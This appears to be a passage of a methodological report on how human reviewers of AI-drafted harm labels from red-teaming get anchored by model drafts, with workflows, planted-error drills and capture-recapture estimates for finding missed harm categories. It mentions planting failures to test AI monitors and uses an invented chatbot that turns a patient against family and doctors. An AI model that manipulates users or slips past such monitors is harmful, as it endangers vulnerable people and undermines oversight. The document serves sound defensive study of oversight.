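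Better models will produce fewer wrong drafts, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them if the remaining errors are more plausible or their attention fades. The share of all labels that are still wrong after review, ignoring right drafts that the reviewer changes, is:

remaining errors = share of drafts that are wrong × undercorrection

Better drafts can improve the labels even when they make people much worse at checking. Suppose a better model reduces wrong drafts from 20% to 5%, while undercorrection rises from 40% to 80%. The remaining errors fall from 8% to 4% of labels. Even if the reviewer caught no errors, only 5% of the labels would be wrong.

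In this example, however, the reviewer's corrections fall from 12 per 100 transcripts to one. A team could reasonably conclude that checking individual labels is no longer worth her time. But if she stops reading transcripts altogether, she can no longer notice a harm that has no label.

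## Which workflows keep the reviewers' judgement independent?

Reviewers' judgement is most independent when at least one of them never sees the model's output. Having everyone decide before seeing the output is cheaper and has more experimental support, but its value depends on what reviewers do once they see it. Warnings had little effect in the school-plan study, so the designs below change what reviewers see or what they have to do.

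| Design | Any test on labelling or a similar task? |
|---|---|
| Decide before the draft appears | Yes, on X-ray findings |
| Second reviewer who sees no draft | Partly, on mammograms where the first reader was a person |
| Cluster without its name | No, only a proposal |
| Several candidate labels | Partly, on legal provisions with arguments attached |
| Written reason for "fits no category" | No, only a proposal |
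| Planted errors | Yes as a measurement, no as a way to improve labels |
| Separate lists before merging | Yes, in two small studies of topic lists |

### Deciding before the draft appears

In this design, the reviewer reads the transcript and records a label. The tool then shows her the model's draft, and she can keep her answer or change it.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses. The first group marked 71% of the findings that the AI had flagged, and the second marked 65%. The gap was 11 points for non-critical findings and two for critical ones, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over critical findings.

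Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's advice took about as long as the other group, with both averaging about 190 seconds per image. Deciding first reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad. On findings with fairly clear answers, the group that decided first was right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when the AI was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, these small differences could be due to chance.

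The radiologists who decided first also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. A red team that uses this design should therefore send disagreements to a third person without waiting for the reviewer to ask.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a larger experiment on an easier task. 199 crowdworkers saw photographs of meals and were asked which ingredient had the most carbohydrate and what should replace it. A simulated AI got the ingredient wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it.

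When the AI was wrong, 64% of people who saw its suggestion from the start chose the same wrong ingredient, compared with 48% under the three slower designs. But only 27% of people using the slower designs found the right ingredient, compared with 49% of people without AI. The slower designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad suggestions. The three didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a pause.

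The approach can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs of this type did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The practice also may not make reviewers better at working alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study of 552 adults who checked health claims. About a week later, those who had seen the evidence and committed to an answer before seeing the AI's did no better on new claims than those who had seen the AI's answer first.

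### Letting the model find what people missed

*WhoSaidIt* shows the benefit of bringing in the model after people have labelled the data. The project, from the language-learning company Duolingo, labels short texts by what they reveal about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. The original annotators seldom gave a wrong label but often found only about half of the true cases. The model caught some that they had missed, including an Italian speaker's remark that something didn't look vegetarian.

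Some of the apparent omissions may have been correct at the time, because the project changed its rules before correcting the labels. For example, it widened the definition of "adult" to cover professional and financial responsibilities.

For the corrected labels, one trained annotator per language judged each text without seeing the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements between annotator and model, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. That default matters because the model also made mistakes, such as labelling a speaker "parent" when the text only mentioned someone's mother.

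*WhoSaidIt* didn't compare this order with the reverse, so it doesn't show how much anchoring the order prevented. The copying model suggests why this order should keep both benefits. Suppose that a person working alone finds 50% of the cases of some harm and the model finds 80%. If she sees the model's drafts first, copies 41% of them and judges the rest herself, she finds 0.41 × 0.8 + 0.59 × 0.5, or 62%. If she labels first and an adjudicator then checks every disagreement, she and the model together can find up to 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 90%, provided that they miss cases independently and the adjudicator recognises the real ones.

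Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 50% of the cases of a harm that the model never labels. Showing her the model's drafts first reduces that share to 0.59 × 0.5, or about 30%. It stays at 50% if she labels before seeing the drafts, and the model can then add cases without removing any, as long as nobody overwrites her first answer.

### When people revise towards the model

Suppose a reviewer records her own label, then switches to the model's draft label in 41% of the cases where the two differ. In the copying model, her final accuracy is the same as if she had seen the draft first and copied it 41% of the time. Deciding first therefore protects the final labels only if it makes reviewers less willing to adopt the draft.

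Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer sometimes keep to their own judgement. The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, experts were much more willing to change their estimates. Their final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own independent estimate and 0.44 to the AI's, and the AI influenced them whether or not its advice would have improved their answer.

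Confidence may explain some of this variation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. A reviewer who vaguely suspects that a transcript shows manipulation, but has no label for it, may therefore give up her suspicion easily.

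In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, then saw an AI's scores and comments. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with wrong ones. The experts objected to the wrong scores 44% of the time and to the accurate ones 10% of the time. They seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21% where the AI's score was wrong and 17% where it was accurate. Only about one in six of the revisions made where the AI's score was wrong moved towards that score.

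The experts raised no objection to more than half of the planted errors, but they mostly kept their own earlier ratings. Software can compare those ratings with the AI's and flag any difference, whether or not the expert objects. This is a good reason to save reviewers' first answers even when they seem alert.

Agreement among the experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the AI's scores. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so practice could account for some of the rise. A team that wants to report agreement should calculate it from the ratings reviewers gave before they saw the AI's scores.

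### A second reviewer who sees no draft

Two people can label the same transcript, one with the model's suggested label and one without it. The best evidence on blinding a second reviewer comes from breast screening, where two readers examine each mammogram and the second can often see the first reader's decision.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see the first reader's decision and 69.8% if they could not. The formula for estimating copying gives a rate of (0.747 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698), or about 0.16. That is well below the rate of about 0.41 for model suggestions in several labelling experiments, though the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

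When the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women, whether or not they were blind to the first reader's decision. Blinding therefore seems to guard against copying a colleague's positive finding, but it made no visible difference when the colleague had not recalled the woman. Copying matters because the process usually ends when the readers agree, whereas a disagreement goes to arbitration. But screening centres chose for themselves whether to blind the second reader, and first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, so other differences between centres may explain part of the result.

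A full second review takes a lot of work. In a series of 99,013 mammograms, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* found that the first reader detected 616 cancers and a blind second reader added 82, or one for about every 1,200 second readings. The second reader also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. A red team can reduce this work by giving the blind reviewer a random sample, but a small sample could easily leave out a rare harm.

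### Hiding the model's names and lists

Reviewers can read a cluster's transcripts before they see the model's name for it. The tool also has to hide the model's descriptions and summaries until then, since either could reveal the name. No experiment seems to have tested this on clusters. The nearest evidence is *First Impressions* (2026), in which AI summaries of user reviews swayed people most when they read the summaries before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinions.

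Even when the cluster's name is hidden, the reviewer can still see which transcripts were grouped together. If she assumes that 40 transcripts belong together, she may look for one name that covers them all. Asking her how many kinds of harm the cluster contains before asking for a name should help.

The company could go further and have reviewers write a complete list of harms without the model's help before anyone merges it with the model's list. The policy-interview and school-plan studies both did this with topics, and in both the merged list included all five topics that the model had missed. The evidence comes from ten people, but it is the only direct test of a workflow designed to catch missing categories. The main drawback is that someone has to read enough transcripts to write a list from scratch.

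### Several candidates, or a written reason

A tool can show three or four draft labels instead of one. In the experiment on illegal posts, people who saw arguments for and against several legal provisions resisted wrong suggestions much better than people who saw a single highlighted provision. A plain list of candidate labels may help less, because it doesn't give reviewers any arguments to compare.

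Reviewers who see candidate labels from several models may also take agreement between the models as independent confirmation. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment that could test this, in which people answer before and after seeing advice from several AIs. Varied candidates help guard against choosing the wrong label from a list, but if every candidate comes from that list, none of them will show reviewers a category it lacks.

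A team might also want a written explanation whenever a reviewer chooses "fits no category", because the explanations would describe possible new harms. But if only that option requires writing, a tired reviewer has an incentive to avoid it. In the emissions experiment, people who had to type a correction rejected fewer drafts.

Requiring a sentence for every choice would be fairer. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment in which 65 students had to justify accepting or rejecting each of eight AI writing suggestions, while another 65 only had to choose. For harm labels, the sentence could describe what the chatbot did in the transcript. "It agreed that his doctors were hiding things" would be useful even if the reviewer then chose the label "medical advice". Reviewers would have to write a sentence per transcript, so a team might require it only for a random sample.

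### Planting known errors

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose that organisations secretly put mistakes into AI advice and see whether people reject them. The organisation would choose mistakes that matter but aren't too obvious, assess the risk, run the drill, repair any harm and retrain people who failed. Hunter and colleagues compare this with the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. They warn that drills could make employees anxious, or so suspicious that they reject good advice.

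Nobody has tested the proposal itself, but airports already do something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds images of weapons to scans of real luggage, gives screeners feedback and records their performance. AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors in this way. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research planted failures in records of AI agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors missed, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

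Planting wrong labels is an easy way for a red team to measure undercorrection, but it takes a fair number of them to get a useful estimate. If a reviewer fails to correct 12 of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The team also has to remove the planted labels before it counts harms.

Planting errors might also make reviewers more alert, but probably only to the kinds of error the team plants. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of similar shapes for a rare T or O. Extra screens with a known target, followed by feedback, helped students find that target elsewhere. When every extra screen contained the same letter, students did not get better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling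 the target they had seen most often.

Reading transcripts is very different from finding letters, but a team that plants only mislabelled privacy cases may end up with reviewers who are good mainly at spotting those. To test for omissions, the team could instead remove a known category from the model's list and see whether reviewers put it back, though this is also only a proposal.

### How a video platform limits the model's vote

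*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that TikTok uses to label videos for problems such as clickbait and sexually suggestive content. For simpler problems, the system accepts the model's label if the model is very confident. Otherwise, a person labels the video. If the person and the model disagree, a second person casts the deciding vote.

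For harder problems, the model replaces one of the two annotators who label each video. A disagreement again brings in another person. The model therefore has at most one vote and can never form a majority alone. Chen and colleagues rejected using two models because the second often gives the same label as the first, which would defeat the purpose of voting.

Quality checkers sample the automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human ones. Chen and colleagues report that the system cut human labour by 27% to 85%, depending on the problem, while matching the quality of human annotators.

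| Rule | Error it guards against | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only confident labels | Mistakes where the model is unsure | Confident mistakes |
| Check a sample of accepted labels | Common confident mistakes | Rare confident mistakes |
| Give the model only one vote | The model outvoting a person | Mistakes that the person shares or copies |

The voting rule works properly only if the person can't see the model's label, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether annotators can. Suppose a person labelling blind would make the same mistake as the model 20% of the time. Then 20% of the model's mistakes would pass without a third opinion. If she instead sees the label, copies it 41% of the time and otherwise judges independently, each copied label effectively gives the model a second vote, and 53% of its mistakes would pass (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.2).

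Checking a random sample can also miss errors. If the model confidently labelled all nine manipulation transcripts "medical advice" and checkers reviewed a random 5% of accepted labels, they would have about a 37% chance of seeing at least one of the nine.

Annotators decide only whether a video breaks a given rule, so a harmful video counts as acceptable if no listed rule covers that type of harm. This suits a platform that enforces existing rules, but a red team also needs to find out which rules are missing.

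### A workflow for the 600 transcripts

In the invented example, the reviewer could see the names while reading five transcripts from each of 12 clusters, for 60 readings in total. A more independent review could work as follows.

The company draws six clusters at random and hides everything the model wrote about them. A reviewer who hasn't seen the model's list reads ten transcripts from each. She writes a sentence about what the chatbot did in each transcript, then names every kind of harm she found in the cluster. If the medical cluster is in the sample, her ten transcripts are very likely to include at least one of the nine odd ones. A second reviewer checks the other six clusters in the ordinary way.

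The tool saves the first reviewer's names for the clusters before it reveals the model's. She can then comment on the differences but can't overwrite her own names. Suppose the two sets differ in substance for three clusters. For the medical cluster, the model has "Requests for medical advice", and she has that plus "Turning a patient against family and doctors".

A colleague puts both versions into the same style, shuffles them and removes any sign of who wrote which. An adjudicator who hasn't seen the model's list reads the same ten transcripts and chooses one version, combines the two or rejects both.

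The teaching-video study shows why the adjudicator shouldn't know which judgements came from the AI. A researcher who had read the AI's comments set the official scores. The AI's average error on a five-point scale was 0.55 points against those scores and 0.85 against the experts' blind consensus. Some of that difference may come from the AI being right where the experts were wrong, since all 12 experts had accepted a video's mistake about when cells copy their DNA and the AI had not. But when the adjudicator knows what the AI said, nobody can separate these valid corrections from anchoring.

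| Step | Readings |
|---|---|
| Blind naming: six clusters, ten transcripts each | 60 |
| Ordinary review: six clusters, five transcripts each | 30 |
| Adjudication: three clusters, ten transcripts each | 30 |
| Total | 120 |

This is twice the work of the original review. If the adjudicator confirms a harm that the model missed, someone should sort the other 30 transcripts in that cluster and name the remaining six clusters blind. That adds 90 readings and brings the total to 210, not counting any further adjudication.

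The draw is the weak point, because the medical cluster has only an even chance of being among the six. Naming all 12 clusters blind would take 120 readings, plus perhaps another 30 for adjudication, while the first two steps in the table take 90. With so few clusters, the company should probably name them all blind and use sampling only for exercises that produce hundreds of clusters.

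## How can a team estimate how many categories remain unfound?

A team can get a rough estimate by having two people list the harms independently and comparing their lists. The estimate is usually too low, and much too low if both people have seen the same draft. A random sample of transcripts can also put an upper limit on how common the unlisted harms are, but not on how many kinds there are.

Incomplete hazard lists are normal, even where safety planning is routine. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* examined method statements, the documents that set out how to do a job safely, on three British building projects. At most 6.7% of the statements identified every hazard they should have.

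### Counting from the overlap

In capture–recapture, biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked animals in a second catch. If two reviewers search the same transcripts, each reviewer's list of harms is like one catch.

For example, one reviewer finds 12 categories, a colleague finds 10, and six are on both lists. The colleague found half of the first reviewer's categories. If she also found half of all the categories that exist, there must be 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. In general, if the reviewers find n1 and n2 categories and share *s*:

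estimated total = n1 × n2 / s

Spoor, Airey and colleagues applied this to clinical trials published in a diabetes journal in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches* (1996). They searched the Medline database and, independently, went through the journal by hand. The overlap implied 160 articles in total, of which the two searches together had missed about two. The method suited this task because the searches missed articles for different reasons. The database had indexed some articles badly, and the person reading had overlooked others.

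Estimates can be much less certain. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes another literature review for which one statistical model estimated 82 missing articles and a second estimated 127.

Software inspection is closer to reviewing harms, because several people read the same document for faults. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared six ways of estimating the total number of defects. It used data from NASA professionals who had inspected documents containing 15 to 29 known defects, and combined them into teams of different sizes. The estimates were generally too low, and none of the six methods was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three inspectors, one of the better methods typically came out 27% too low. A red team with two reviewers should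 therefore treat its estimate as closer to a minimum.

### When both reviewers have seen the same draft

A shared draft makes the overlap look larger than the reviewers' own searches would have made it. Suppose the transcripts contain 30 categories of harm and the model's draft lists 12 of them. Both reviewers copy all 12, and each finds six of the other 18, with two in common. Each list then has 18 categories, and the lists share 14:

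18 × 18 / 14 ≈ 23

The reviewers have found 22 different categories, so they would conclude that about one is missing. In fact, eight are missing.

The correction is to leave out the draft's categories, apply the formula to what the reviewers found themselves, and add the 12 back:

12 + (6 × 6 / 2) = 30

This works only if the team has recorded which categories came from the draft and the reviewers have searched beyond it. If both reviewers copy the draft's 12 categories and add nothing, the uncorrected formula gives 12 × 12 / 12 = 12, which makes the list look complete. The corrected formula gives no answer, because there are no added categories whose overlap could be measured. Even when it gives an answer, the draft may have steered both reviewers towards the same additions, in which case the estimate will be too low.

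The corrected figure is also imprecise. If the reviewers had shared one of their own categories instead of two, the estimated total would have been 48, and if they had shared three, it would have been 24. Spoor and colleagues give a version of the formula, due to Chapman, that is better for small samples:

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (s + 1) − 1

This gives an estimate of about 15 categories outside the draft instead of 18, with a 95% interval that reaches about 24. The total could therefore plausibly range from the 22 already found to about 36.

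### Some categories are harder to find

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in Gaza, lists the assumptions behind the formula. For harm categories, the assumptions are that both reviewers search the same transcripts and work independently, that someone matches their lists correctly, and that every category is equally easy to find.

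The last assumption is the least realistic. If each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of 15 obvious categories and a 20% chance of finding each of 15 subtle ones, each finds 15 categories on average, and they share about ten, mostly obvious ones. The formula then gives a total of about 22. The reviewers have found about 20 between them, so they would think that about two were missing, when about ten are missing and nearly all of those are subtle.

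Matching the lists is difficult because harm categories have no agreed names. One reviewer may write "emotional manipulation" where another writes "turning a patient against his family". If the team wrongly treats these as different harms, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. If it merges harms that are different, the estimate is too low. Reviewers with different specialisms can also push the estimate up. A psychiatrist and a security engineer might each find harms in their own field, so their lists would overlap little.

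Replacing the two people with two automatic searches, such as two language models, doesn't avoid these problems. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) ran two such searches over the same 2,000 prediction markets. The searches flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common, which gave an estimated total of 91. According to the paper, this estimate is too low if the searches tend to find the same items.

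More searches help, because the team can see how many categories turned up only once. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes a system that uses such counts to estimate the total number of bugs from crowdworkers' reports. In its worked example, six batches of reports contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared in only one batch, and the system estimated a total of 24. A red team with many attackers could use the same method on batches of their transcripts, if people identify the harms without a shared draft.

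### Why the formula fails for the policy experts

In the policy-interview study, one member of the unassisted pair found 14 topics and the other found 21, with eight in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 14 × 21 / 8, or about 37 topics, compared with the 27 they found together.

That would mean ten missing topics, but the two experts apparently didn't read the same documents. In the script that Choi and colleagues prepared for participants, each team receives four interviews and each person reads two. If the partners divided the interviews, neither could find a topic that came up only in the other's half. Even if each found every topic in their own half, they could have produced lists of 14 and 21 topics with eight in common, and the formula would have implied that ten topics were missing when none were.

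Dividing the documents makes the estimate too high, while differences in how easy the topics were to find make it too low. Nobody can tell which effect was larger, so 37 isn't usable even as a rough figure. A red team that splits its transcripts between two reviewers to save time will have the same problem. It would need to give both reviewers some of the same transcripts and apply the formula only to the harms they found in those transcripts.

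### What a blind sample can rule out

Suppose a reviewer who hasn't seen the model's list reads 300 transcripts chosen at random and finds no harm that the list lacks. If a share *p* of all transcripts contained an unlisted harm, the chance of this result would be:

(1 − p)^300

If about 1% of transcripts had an unlisted harm, the team would have a 5% chance of finding none in its sample. Finding none therefore lets the team put a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the share of transcripts with an unlisted harm. Kaur (2026) uses the same reasoning in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for tests that find no harmful outputs. Dividing three by the number of items checked, a shortcut known as the rule of three, gives nearly the same limit.

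In an exercise as large as Anthropic's, with 38,961 attacks, 1% would still be about 390 transcripts. A sample of 300 would miss a harm present in 0.5% of transcripts about 22% of the time. These figures also depend on the reviewer recognising the harm whenever she reads it. If she recognises it only half the time, the upper limit doubles to about 2%, and the chance of missing the harm present in 0.5% of transcripts rises to 47%.

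The team should draw the transcripts individually. If it takes ten transcripts from each of 30 attackers, each attacker's ten may be similar and so contain less information than ten unrelated ones. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of transcripts per attacker and *ρ* is their correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 transcripts provide about as much information as 158 unrelated ones, and the limit rises to roughly 2%.

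If the sample does contain unlisted harms, the team can use the Good–Turing estimate, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies to machine-learning systems. The estimate is the number of categories seen exactly once divided by the number of transcripts. Three such categories in 300 transcripts would suggest about a 1% chance that the next transcript contains a category not yet seen.

### Deciding when to stop

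A team might add each new harm to its list and keep reading until it has gone 300 transcripts without finding another. The 1% limit would then be too low, because the team has given itself many chances to get such a run by luck.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a limit that remains valid whenever testing stops. Their method works like a bet that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value *u*. After each test session, the gambler's money is multiplied by:

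1 + λ(u − z)

Here *z* is 1 if the session shows a new kind of failure and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* sets the size of the bet. While the real chance of a new kind of failure is still *u* or more, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the money would grow 20-fold at most 5% of the time. So a 20-fold gain is good evidence that the chance has fallen below *u*. With *u* at 1% and *λ* at 1, that gain takes 302 sessions in a row without a new kind of failure, and a single one would wipe out 99% of the money. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so early discoveries reduce the money less.

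Li and colleagues tested the method on recorded sessions with coding agents, which they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. Another version takes most labels from a cheap, fallible labeller and checks only a sample. It needed only 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions. In this test, the trusted labels also came from a language model, though a developer could have people supply them.

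This saving requires every real failure to have some chance of receiving a trusted label, including those that the cheap labeller marked as harmless. Somebody also has to decide whether each failure is a new kind. If a model decides, it may count the manipulated patient as another case of "medical advice", and the limit would keep falling even though nobody had found the harm.

### Searching for rare, severe harms

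Random samples are a poor way to find rare harms. Kaur calculates that a test needs 2,995 random trials to have more than a 95% chance of finding a harm that occurs in 0.1% of trials, and 29,956 for one that occurs in 0.01%. Even that lower rate could be unacceptable for a severe harm, since it means 100 cases in every million conversations. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can limit the expected harm from unseen failures if a failure too rare to appear in any sample could do unlimited damage.

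A targeted search can provide more evidence with much less work. Kaur compares how likely a red-teaming campaign is to succeed against a dangerous model (*q1*) and against an acceptable one (*q0*). If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by:

(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

In Kaur's invented example, the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. Ordinary prompts meant to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 harmless results to cut the odds as much. If the campaign instead succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models, its failure would cut the odds only to two thirds.

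A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt builds on earlier ones. The team also has to estimate *q1* by running the campaign on a model known to have the problem.

The drawback is that someone has to think of the harm first. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, describes starting from what a new model can do. When models became more persuasive, the company's red team considered how people could misuse that ability. A team could similarly ask what might go wrong when lonely or ill people confide in a chatbot, and have a psychiatrist test the chatbot.

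The team should keep the results of targeted searches apart from its random sample, because they say little about how common a harm is.

### Recording how people reviewed the labels

The claim "reviewed by humans" is hard to judge without details. In the invented exercise, the reviewer approved the labels for 600 transcripts after reading 60 with the model's cluster names on screen, and the claim would still be true. A useful record would include the following.

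| What to record | What an outsider can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Who saw the drafts, and whether they had already decided | Whether agreement between reviewers is independent evidence |
| Share of transcripts reviewed blind, and how the team chose them | How common unlisted harms could still be |
| Undercorrection on planted errors, with the number and type of errors | How many wrong drafts probably remain |
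| Categories that people added, and whether those people had seen the drafts | Whether reviewers looked beyond the model's list |
| Each reviewer's list before merging | Roughly how many categories remain unfound |
| Why the team stopped | Whether it accepted a reasonable risk |

Literature reviewers also have to decide when to stop looking. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* argues that reviewers who stop early should explain why and assess the risk that they have missed relevant papers.

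Every count also needs a clear unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of responses was harmful. A red team should likewise say whether its reviewers read transcripts, summaries or only cluster names.

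The record should describe the planted errors, because easy ones make reviewers seem better at finding errors than they are. Briand and colleagues cite an argument from software testing that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

If annotators added no categories to the model's list, the list may have been complete, or they may have missed categories because they all started from it. An outsider could be more confident in the list if someone who had never seen it had also read a large random sample and found no categories outside it.
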